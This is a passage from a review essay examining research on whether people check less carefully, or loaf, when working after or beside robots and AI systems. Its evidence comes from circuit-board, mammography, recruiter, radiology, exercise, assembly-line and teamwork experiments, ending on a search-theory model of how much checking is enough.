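| Images containing a target | 26% | 10% |
| Targets the partner marked in the first three quarters | All | All |
| Targets the partner marked in the last quarter | 19 of 24 | 0 of 9 |
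| Unmarked targets found by second inspectors | 3.30 of 5 (66%) | 3.05 of 9 (34%) |
| Same targets found by people working alone | 4.23 of 5 (85%) | 3.21 of 9 (36%) |

The difference between the two tasks doesn't show that people become careless after a robot but not after a person. Targets in the mammogram task were rare for everyone, so having a partner made less difference to how often people encountered them. Caruso and colleagues found that larger differences in prevalence produced larger shifts, which would help to explain why the gap was bigger in the circuit-board task. The human partner also stopped marking anything in the last quarter, and the second inspectors may have noticed. The area they searched then held steady or rose slightly, while it kept falling in the other groups. Cymek attributes this to the partner's misses. Panda kept marking most of the defects, so people working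 after it had no similar warning.

In the mammogram experiment, second inspectors also raised significantly fewer false alarms than people working alone. They may have become more reluctant to report targets, or they may have searched less attentively and so marked fewer harmless spots. We can't tell which from false alarms alone.

Adding two groups to the circuit-board experiment would better separate the possible explanations. One group would work alone on boards with as few defects as Panda left unmarked. The other would see Panda's marks but believe that a person had made them. If the group working alone did as badly as the robot's partners, a social explanation would be unnecessary.

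*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivated people are less prone to missing rare targets, so a partner who lowers motivation could make the effect worse. The difference in prevalence is a flaw in the experiment, but it also occurs in real checking, because any reliable first checker, human or machine, leaves few errors for the second. People who check second will therefore tend to miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even if none of them loafs.

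### Software instead of a robot

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the circuit-board experiment. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch chose a physical robot because they thought people would be more likely to see it as a social partner, and they suggested that others test AI systems without a body.

The nearest equivalents come from research on computer-aided detection, software that points out possible cancers on medical images. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments in which 152 people in total, none with specialist training, looked for cancer in mammograms. Each person judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. In two experiments it displayed a message only when it suspected cancer, and in the other two it gave a verdict on every image. Some messages sounded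 certain ("Cancer Present") and others were more cautious ("Cancer Likely").

In all these arrangements, participants relied so heavily on the software that they missed cancers it had failed to flag. Patterson and Kunar had no group without software, but they cite earlier experiments in which people missed more of the unflagged cancers with software than without it. Those experiments placed visible marks on the images, which can draw the eye away from everything else. Patterson and Kunar put their messages beside the image, and participants still relied too heavily on the software, so distracting marks cannot be the whole cause.

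People missed fewer cancers when the software's message was definite and appeared only on suspicious images. The benefit of definite wording is surprising because an earlier study found that people relied less on such software when researchers described it as more fallible.

The rarity of cancer in unflagged images may also have played a part. Cancer was present in 18% of the images the software flagged but only 5% of those it did not, compared with 10% overall. A participant who learned this pattern would have become more reluctant to report cancer in an unflagged image, whether or not the software felt like a partner.

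The order of the checks also matters. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched each mammogram themselves before seeing the software's marks. People had the software's help in both arrangements, so that help alone cannot explain the difference. Blinded and nonblinded checks in the chemical task differed in a similar way.

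### Loafing on AI advice

Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) also applied the idea of loafing to decisions that people make with AI advice. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, they define algorithmic loafing as mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through. They proposed that a run of correct recommendations would induce it, and tested this with 239 people who made decisions in a criminal-justice scenario under eight conditions. They also tested whether greater transparency would reduce loafing, either through explanations of the AI's recommendations or through an external human approver who validated decisions.

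None of this usually changed how accurate people's decisions were overall. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only explanations were better at overriding it, while those in whom the researchers had tried to induce loafing did poorly.

As in the circuit-board result, a reliable machine seems harmless until it makes a mistake. But algorithmic loafing, as Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues define it, does not require a shared task and is closer to automation bias than to social loafing. People who have just seen a series of correct recommendations also have a reason to expect another, and they may follow the next one for that reason, without being lazy or feeling that the AI shares the work.

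Theory does not clearly predict whether the human approver in the experiment should make people more or less careful. An approver who examines people's decisions increases their evaluation potential, which should make them more careful. But the approver might also catch their mistakes, which gives them a reason to be less careful. If both effects were present, they could have partly cancelled out.

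Experiments on open-ended teamwork suggest that any effect depends on the setting. *Idle Minds* (2025) reports a series of experiments in which the effect of AI teammates on loafing varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge.

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), people discussed a problem in groups that included an AI agent, and the researchers varied how prominently the interface displayed the agent. Participants reported less loafing when the AI appeared as an equal member at a round table than when it sat at the edge of the screen or in a separate breakout space. This difference appeared in only one of the two discussion roles, and the study measured loafing with a questionnaire. Still, the result conflicts with the assumption behind the choice of Panda, that people are more likely to loaf the more they see a machine as a social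 partner.

A study of a more demanding kind of checking found a larger loss, though the result is harder to interpret. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) had teams look for errors in published social science. Teams working without AI found significantly more major errors than teams with AI assistance. However, the AI assisted the teams rather than checking the work first, and the error counts cannot show whether the assisted teams put in less effort, followed bad suggestions or lost time to the tool.

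## Do experienced professionals also put in less effort beside an AI?

Nearly everyone in the experiments with robots and AI was a student or had no training in the task. Professionals should find it easier to spot a bad suggestion, but they also have more practice at saving themselves effort. Outside software, the best evidence comes from studies of recruiters and radiologists. Some of these studies recorded how long people took, what they clicked on or where they looked, while others recorded only their answers.

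### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

In 2022, Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether recruiters become less careful as their AI gets better. He expected them to, and set out his reasoning in a small model. An algorithm gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* describes how precise the algorithm is. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is

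sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

The recruiter can follow the algorithm or spend effort *C* examining the candidate herself, which always shows whether the candidate is suitable. A correct decision is worth 1 to her on the same scale, so she examines a candidate only if the chance that the candidate is suitable lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.1. With *a* = 2, the algorithm alone judges 75% of candidates correctly. The recruiter examines the 80% who score between 0.1 and 0.9, and gets 1% of her decisions wrong. With *a* = 3, the algorithm alone judges 87.5% correctly, and she examines only the 41% who score between 0.25 and 0.75. Her error rate rises to 1.6% even though the algorithm has improved. She is still better off by her own standards, because she values the effort she saves more than she minds the extra mistakes. With a much more precise algorithm (*a* = 5), her error rate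 falls to 0.7%.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. He paid them their usual rates for an hour, about $40 on average, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers.

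He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One worked without an AI, one with a "bad AI" that judged 75% of candidates correctly, one with a "good AI" that judged 85% correctly, and one with a "perfect" AI that passed on the true answers. The bad and good AIs were real algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, the last eight with the AI, and then judged 32 without feedback. Each application at first showed only the candidate's name and a set of buttons that revealed the rest, and the website recorded clicks and time.

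The results in the table cover the final 32 applications, are adjusted for differences between the recruiters, and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.

| Group | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Bad AI | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Good AI | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
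| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Better AI lowered effort only compared with worse AI. Recruiters with the good AI took 1.4 seconds less than those with no AI, but this could easily be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from about five seconds less to two seconds more. Recruiters with the bad AI clearly took longer than everyone else, by about 50%. They did not click significantly more often, so they seem to have spent longer on much the same information. Their extra time shrank from 12.5 seconds on the first 16 of these applications to 7.8 seconds on the last 16.

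The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap between the good and bad AI groups in the table could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence. On that scale the bad AI group did better, at 7.37 against 7.16, with a p-value of .05 or .06 depending on the adjustments.

It is also doubtful that recruiters with the good AI lost accuracy by following it too readily, since always following it would have made them right 85% of the time. The averages in the table imply that they overruled it on about 26 of every 100 candidates, and that it was right about 18 of those. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that careful review always gives the right answer, but these recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, who were told it was right in more than 99% of cases, overruled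 it 15% of the time and read for almost as long as recruiters with no AI.

The table shows that recruiters agreed with the bad AI on only 53% of candidates, which is hard to explain. A recruiter who ignored the AI completely, and was right 72% of the time, would still agree with it on about 61%. To agree on only 53% and still be right 75% of the time, the recruiters would have had to correct nearly every mistake the AI made while overruling it almost as often when it was right. The agreement rates are therefore weak evidence that a worse AI kept people alert.

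Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the bad AI mainly to experienced recruiters. Recruiters who rated themselves as experienced gained more from it than the others, and those who had used AI in recruiting slowed down the most. But the differences between these subgroups are small relative to their margins of error, so they could be due to chance.

The experiment has become well known for a stronger result than it found. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, from a popular book, that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the experiment they did about two points better, though that difference may also be due to chance. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the p-value was borderline and the two groups read very similar descriptions of their AI. For example, one group read that the good AI had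 made "a few mistakes" on close calls, and the other that the bad AI had made "some mistakes". He is more optimistic that the result for time would replicate.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which revisited it in 2026, still cites the 2022 working paper.

Even a clear fall in effort would not have been good evidence of social loafing, because each recruiter made the final decision alone and earned a bonus for her own accuracy, so evaluation potential was high. The recruiters also read quickly to begin with. At 20 seconds each, 44 applications take about 15 minutes of a paid hour, so effort had more room to rise than to fall.

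### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The best-known evidence on radiologists is about their answers rather than their effort. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

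When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

These figures probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion. Correct suggestions raise accuracy, so part of the gap comes from losing that help. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) avoids this problem by having nine readers judge the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share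 fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experience protects people completely.

None of these figures shows that anyone looked less carefully. A radiologist might study an image for as long as usual, find it ambiguous and let the AI decide. The Radiological Society of North America reported that Dratsch and colleagues planned to use eye tracking next to find out how radiologists reach their decisions.

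In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists assessed breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes with a misleading risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. Carelessness in reading the images is an unlikely reason for these bad recommendations, because the trainees had categorised the images correctly before they deferred to the AI.

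### How long they read and where they look

Three recent studies timed radiologists with and without AI, and none found that they read faster with it. The largest, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The study varied whether they saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was an academic model from 2019, so its accuracy is a poor guide to current systems, but the study still shows how radiologists responded to it.

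The software recorded active time and clicks, but the researchers did not explicitly tell participants this. Radiologists spent about 154 seconds on a patient without AI or clinical history, and the AI added about six seconds. Most earned a fixed amount per case, so slowing down lowered their hourly pay.

They also paid attention to the AI, since their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

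Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their judgment. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at two to one. The AI has responded to the same shadow, and its result alone would also double the odds. If she treats the two as separate evidence, she arrives at four to one, although the AI's result adds little to what she had already seen. A radiologist can make this mistake without putting in less effort. Bonuses for accuracy also made no significant difference to the results, which is further reason to doubt that lack of effort was the problem.

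Radiologists can spend about as long on an image when they have AI support but look at less of it. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI that scored suspicious regions. Reading time barely changed, at 29.4 seconds without the AI and 30.8 with it. But with the AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the lesions, up from 4.4.

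Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and overall the radiologists became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. But they may be more likely to miss cancers that the AI fails to mark, since they now look less at the areas where these lie. The circuit-board experiment did not show whether the robot's partners had shifted their attention in this way, but here the eye tracker recorded such a shift in trained specialists. However, half of the mammograms contained a cancer, far more than in real screening.

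In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with it. Their median detection rate for the 14 cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second rather than 0.47.

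A 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why detection fell by nearly half. The readers more likely looked at many of the cancers they missed and dismissed them, or looked without taking in what they saw, as some of the students on the simulated space capsule seem to have done. Taib and colleagues do not report reading times, so total effort may still have fallen.

The AI also wrongly flagged 14 cases without cancer, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, compared with 21% without it. If they had simply deferred to the AI, they should have done worse. They may have become more reluctant to report cancer in general, which would lower both detection and false alarms. The AI's scores may also have reassured them, since it displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a low score suggests little cause for concern. Every reader worked without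 the AI first, so seeing the cases a second time may also have helped.

AI marks can even lead people to examine more of an image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. On images where the box was correct, they read for 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes and covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. But all three read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so familiarity with the task may have made them quicker the second time.

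The three radiologists also differed widely, which the averages don't show. One followed the boxes in 95% of cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. On the 12 images where the boxes failed to mark a nodule, this radiologist's accuracy was 67% without boxes and 17% with them, while the other two did slightly better with the boxes. This radiologist was also by far the fastest with the boxes, taking about 5 seconds an image compared with 13 to 15 for the others, but was slightly faster without them, so the AI doesn't seem to have caused the speed.

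Reading time per image is also different from a department's total workload. In a large Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut reading workload by 44% by reducing the number of readings, so that figure doesn't measure how carefully radiologists did each one.

### Reduced effort or lost skill?

Someone who works with AI for months may also do worse because they are out of practice. Reduced effort affects the case at hand, and people can reverse it as soon as they decide to take more care, but lost skill remains even when they try their hardest. The recruiter experiment lasted about an hour, and the radiology experiments compared readings with and without AI over a few sessions, so they are evidence about how people handle individual cases.

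To test for lost skill, researchers have to measure how professionals perform without the AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Sánchez treats this drop as a tentative sign of harm, because other things may also have changed between the two periods.

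If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have got used to searching less thoroughly and kept the habit when working without AI. The detection rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but recording how long the doctors searched and where they looked would help. If they searched as thoroughly as before and still missed more adenomas, lost skill would be the likelier explanation.

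## Does the theory of group effort apply when the partner is a machine?

None of the studies of recruiters and radiologists included a human colleague for comparison, so they cannot show whether people respond to an AI as they would to a human partner. Karau and Williams developed the collective effort model for groups of people. Parts of it require only a partner who does useful work, which a machine can do, but others require one who forms opinions of people, suffers from unfair treatment or gains from the group's success. The table shows what the model predicts for someone working with a machine instead of an equally good human.

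| Part of the model | What changes with a machine | Predicted effort beside the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Nothing, if people think it is equally reliable | The same |
| Evaluation potential | The partner does not judge, but may record everything | Lower, unless somebody reads the records |
| Value of the group's success | The partner gains nothing from it | Lower among people who care about a teammate's reward |
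| Fairness | The partner neither shirks nor minds doing all the work | Higher or lower, depending on which of these matters more |

Suppose a scanner replaces Tom, who checked parcels after Maria, and she believes it catches as many mistakes as he did. A careful check is then worth as much to her as before. If she instead expects scanners to be more accurate than people, she might check less, but she would also check less beside a person she thought was as accurate as the scanner.

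Evaluation potential could fall or rise when the partner is a machine. It could fall because the scanner has no opinion of Maria. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told people that an interviewer was either a human or a computer and kept its behaviour the same. People did more to please or appease the supposed human. But a machine can also log every parcel Maria opens and how long she looks at it, which gives a supervisor far more to judge her by than Tom could remember.

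A machine is also harder to blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people rated their own responsibility after a moral failure at work. The average was 47.8 among those paired with an AI and 40.8 among those paired with a person. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which, according to Paderborn University's *ISF publication* (2021), participants instead tended to cede responsibility to a virtual assistant and showed signs of loafing. How responsible people feel after a failure is a poor guide to how carefully they worked.

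The effect of fairness is harder to predict. A scanner that checks every parcel gives Maria no reason to suspect her partner of slacking and slack in return. But it also removes a reason to work, since she might feel guilty about leaving the job to Tom but not to a scanner. People do apply some norms of fairness to machines, though. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people worked longer and better for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different computer.

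People's expectancy, their belief that trying harder will improve their own performance, can fall when they work with any much stronger partner. *In competition, people get discouraged by competent robots* (Lefkowitz, 2019) describes a Cornell-led experiment in which people competed against a robot for cash prizes. When the robot was beating them, they considered themselves less competent and tried slightly less hard. The robot was a rival rather than a teammate, but confidence also affected how much people loafed beside AI teammates in *Idle Minds*.

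### Exercising with a software partner

Researchers can use the Köhler effect to test the social parts of the model, because they can give people a human or a software partner that performs identically. In *Cyber Buddy is Better than No Buddy*, Feltz, Forlenza and colleagues (2014) asked 120 students to hold five plank exercises for as long as they could. After a rest, the students repeated the exercises alone or with a partner on a screen.

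There were three kinds of partner: a recorded person whom students believed to be exercising live in another laboratory, the same recording with a cartoon-like effect, and a simple animated figure. The researchers told students that the last two were computer-generated. They also told everyone with a partner that their partner had lasted 40% longer in the first round, and that the team's score would be the time of whoever stopped first. The partner always outlasted the student.

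| Partner in the second round | Change in total holding time | Gain over exercising alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | −47.0 seconds | – |
| Animated figure | −18.4 seconds | 28.6 seconds |
| Cartoon-like recording | −9.8 seconds | 37.2 seconds |
| Supposed live human | +33.1 seconds | 80.1 seconds |

Software partners made people hold on longer, but the gain was less than half of that with a human partner. The gain with the animated figure is uncertain because it lost statistical significance when Feltz and colleagues adjusted for first-round times differently. *Motivation in Team Exergames* (2021) reports that later experiments with software partners also found a smaller effect.

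Under the scoring rule, the team's score was always the student's own time, because the partner never stopped first. Each extra second the student held on added one second to the score, whichever partner the student had. Instrumentality therefore cannot explain why students tried harder for the human.

Appearance doesn't seem to explain it either. Students rated the cartoon-like partner about as human as the live one, yet they held the exercises much longer with the partner they believed was a person. They may have cared more about letting a person down or looking weak in front of one. Expectancy may also have contributed. Before the second round, students with software partners predicted they could hold the exercises for about 183 seconds in total, compared with 244 seconds for those with a human partner.

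In the plank exercise, the team fails as soon as one member stops, so the weaker member is indispensable, whereas a redundant check succeeds if either member finds the error, so the team can easily do without the weaker checker. *An empirical link between motivation gain and NBA statistics* notes that the Köhler effect is more relevant to the first kind of task and social compensation to the second. The exercise studies are evidence that people have weaker social motives when their partner is software, but not that a better AI checker will make a human checker try harder.

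### An assembly line with one robot

Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, came closest to directly comparing human and machine colleagues. They put 192 people to work on a computerised assembly line with three positions. Each worker had 12 seconds to copy one colour of a pattern onto a grid before it passed to the next worker. In half the conditions, a robot, which was actually a computer program, took one of the three positions. It filled squares correctly, filled them incorrectly or left them blank at the average human rates. Everyone knew which position the robot held.

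Every correct square earned one cent and every wrong one lost a cent. Some groups split the total equally, and in others each worker kept what she had earned. Corgnet and colleagues assumed that people might care about a human teammate's pay but not about a robot's. Suppose a worker values a teammate's money half as much as her own. Under equal sharing with two human teammates, a correct square is worth

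1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.67 cents

to her. If a robot replaces one teammate, the value falls to 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5 cents. A selfish worker values the square at 0.33 cents in both cases. Under individual pay, the worker keeps the full cent and her teammates' pay does not change, so caring about them makes no difference. Envy might, because a worker who hates to earn less than other people has no such feeling about a robot.

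People in groups with a robot produced about 8 cents less in each five-minute round than people in all-human groups, out of a possible 370 or so, a loss of roughly 2%. The loss was 9.6 cents under team pay and 7.5 cents under individual pay. Corgnet and colleagues emphasise the loss under team pay, including in the published version, *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), but the two estimates are too close to show that the pay scheme mattered.

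A human observer made a larger difference. Under team pay, people in the middle position produced 35 cents more when the next worker in line, who would receive their grid, was a person rather than the robot. Under individual pay, the difference was only 5 cents. This fits a version of evaluation potential in which people do not want a colleague to see them lowering that colleague's pay. However, a middle worker with a person after her had the robot before her, and vice versa, so some of the 35 cents could reflect how people respond to the worker before them.

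The evidence is weaker for altruism than for envy. Under team pay, altruistic workers produced 16 cents less with a robot in the group and the others 6 cents less, but the second figure is so imprecise that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Under individual pay, people who disliked earning less than others produced 19 cents less with a robot in the group, while the rest produced the same amount with or without one. Workers reported much the same mood in all conditions, so they do not seem to have slowed down out of dislike for the robot.

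Each worker had a separate colour to fill in, so even a reliable robot could not make a person's effort unnecessary, as it can when both check the same work. People worked slightly less hard beside the robot than beside another person. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment does not show that people loafed beside the robot.

In Corgnet's experiment, nobody received the robot's third of the team's earnings. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development paper that draws on a review of more than 160 studies, reports that people's willingness to cooperate with machines depends strongly on what happens to the machine's earnings. In some studies, a "token player" collects them. An inspector whose work protects patients or passengers has a reason to value the result whether or not her partner is human, so altruism may matter less in her job than in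 Corgnet's experiment.

### Teams that include an AI

Studies of more realistic teamwork give researchers less control over what the partner does. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to create advertisements, pairing each with another person or an AI agent. The agent could chat, write text and choose or generate images. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, but about 94% of those with an AI recognised it.

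In Ju and Aral's study, people with an AI partner made 73% fewer edits to the text than people with a human partner, but they sent 56% more messages and submitted 50% more advertisements each. A larger share of their messages dealt with the task and a smaller share was social, so they seem to have moved some of their effort from writing to giving instructions. The study did not include a group working alone or measure total effort.

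Ju and Aral also report that people delegated more to an AI, because it wrote 58% of the text while partners in human pairs wrote 50%. But the shares of two people always average 50%, however willing they are to hand over work, so the comparison does not show that people are more willing to delegate to machines. Delegation is also not necessarily loafing. People who delegated more to the AI produced text that independent raters judged to be better, which is a good reason to let it write. They also submitted fewer advertisements, and Ju and Aral suggest that they may have been less engaged overall. The October 2024 experiment used GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available now. If instrumentality explains the behaviour, people should hand over more to a better model.

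Two smaller studies examined loafing more directly. In Siemon and Wank (2021), *Collaboration With AI-Based Teammates*, people with an AI teammate did not rate effort significantly differently, but their contributions were shorter and less detailed. This would be expected if people loaf without noticing, as Torka and colleagues found they often do. The contributions could also be shorter because people skip courtesies with a machine. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, had 28 people brainstorm in groups of four with a chatbot's help, and concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing. Some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. With only seven groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

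In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, people reported less loafing when the AI was placed at the table, which makes sense if a more prominent machine exerts some social pressure. The 18 pairs in the study also cooperated more and examined the AI's contributions more critically when it shared their space. But the conditions also differed in how the AI could take part. It could speak at any time when it was at the table, but only when invited when it was at the edge of the screen, and in the breakout version each person consulted it privately. People may have stayed more involved because the AI kept joining in, rather than because they felt it was judging them.

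In a flight simulation, people were more active beside a teammate presented as an AI. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a virtual spacecraft through rings, with each member controlling a different aspect of its movement. In 12 teams, the third member was "Alice", presented as an advanced AI but actually an expert member of the research team. The other ten teams had three participants. People flying with Alice used their controls more often, talked less and passed through fewer rings.

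Qin and colleagues think these people were compensating for the AI's perceived shortcomings. That would resemble social compensation, but there are other possible explanations. Pilots could not leave their own controls to Alice, so they had little opportunity to loaf. The more frequent control movements might also be overcorrections rather than extra effort, especially since the participants' dilated pupils suggested they were more agitated. The comparison is also weaker because the human-only teams flew in an earlier phase of the study, with a novice in the position that Alice's expert later filled. An expert may fly the craft in a way that makes the others correct its course more often.

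Poor coordination is an alternative explanation for some losses in teams with AI, as it was for Ringelmann's rope pullers. In Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), Bruce Kogut describes an experiment he ran with Dell'Acqua and Patryk Perkowski. They had 110 two-person teams collect ingredients in a Super Mario game, and after six rounds they replaced one member of some teams with an AI player. The AI was better than most humans when playing alone, but its teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than unchanged teams in the first round after the switch. The gap then halved and was gone by the last round.

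In surveys, people reported less motivation and effort after the AI joined. But performance recovered within six rounds, which is better explained by teams learning to coordinate with a new player than by a lasting loss of motivation. All-human teams that had to avoid colliding with a team containing an AI also did worse at first, which supports the same explanation. Highly skilled players even collected slightly more with an AI teammate.

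### Is the machine a tool or a teammate?

Kathleen Richardson, a professor of ethics and culture of AI at De Montfort University, rejects the idea that people loaf beside robots. Commenting on the circuit-board experiment in remarks republished by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, she said that workers let a tool do something when they think it can. On this view, an inspector who relies on Panda's marks is not loafing, just as someone who relies on a calculator is not. Richardson also suspected poor management, and predicted that people would try harder if they earned a bonus for finding errors.

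Offering a bonus would not show which account is right, because the collective effort model predicts the same effect as the other account. Both also predict that people will check less when they work after a more reliable machine. They differ over whether people respond to a machine in ways that its usefulness alone cannot explain.

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 students rank 12 items by their value for surviving in a desert, and then discuss the ranking with a computer. They told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with the computer, and the other half that they were working as individuals. Separately, they told half that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count. The computer gave everyone the same information, and its ranking always differed from the student's by the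 same amount.

The team name had no effect. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions. Nass and colleagues concluded that people readily form teams with computers, with the same effects as joining a human team.

This supports only part of the case against Richardson. The experiment had no human partner, so the claim that the effects are the same relies on earlier research with people. A shared evaluation also gives students a practical reason to pay attention to the computer's answers. And the researchers measured agreement rather than effort. A second checker who agrees more readily with the first may miss more errors even if she works as hard as ever.

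The exercise and assembly-line experiments are better evidence, and they partly support both sides. Feltz's students held on for longer with a software partner than alone, although the scoring gave them no extra reward for doing so. The partner may have acted as a pacemaker, but the effect cannot have come from a tool doing part of the work, because the software did none of the student's exercise. Yet people tried even harder with a partner they believed was human, and Corgnet's workers did slightly more in all-human groups. Researchers who study loafing beside robots often assume that it occurs because workers see the machine as a teammate. These results suggest that seeing it as less than a teammate can also reduce effort, because a human colleague gives people reasons to work that a machine does not.

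### Partners with identical output

To settle how much this matters for checking, researchers would have to give people a human and a machine partner with identical output. Ju and Aral propose two similar experiments on teamwork, one varying only whether people know that their partner is an AI and the other varying only how capable the AI is. This is easier to do with inspection than with conversation, because people cannot recognise an AI from marks on an image.

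The circuit-board experiment would become such a test if some participants believed that a colleague had made Panda's marks. Researchers would also have to show everyone the same record of the partner's accuracy. Otherwise, people who expect machines to be more accurate would check less for that reason alone. Researchers could also vary whether participants expected to be evaluated individually or together with their partner.

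If people searched equally carefully after the colleague and the robot, the partner's reliability and the evaluation would be enough to explain their behaviour, and Richardson could reasonably say that talk of teammates adds nothing to the explanation. If they searched less after the robot, that would suggest that missing social motives played a part in the assembly-line experiment. They might instead search less after the human, perhaps because they felt awkward correcting a colleague.

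Such an experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting the average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis requires about 80 people in each group, but only 20 people worked with Panda. The difference in effort between people with a human partner and people with a machine partner could well be smaller than the difference between working with a partner and working alone. Detecting it would then require even larger groups.

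## Is checking less beside a reliable AI loafing or good sense?

An experiment with otherwise identical human and machine partners could show whether people search less after a machine than after a human, but not whether they search too little. Judging that requires a standard for how much checking is right. If the machine hardly ever errs, skimming its work may be a better use of time than rereading every line.

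### How much checking is enough?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derived such a standard from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. Lijo's worker receives a draft from an AI and decides how many minutes, *V*, to spend checking it. If the draft contains an error, her chance of finding it in that time is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

where *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. With *k* = 5, she finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in 15, so each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before.

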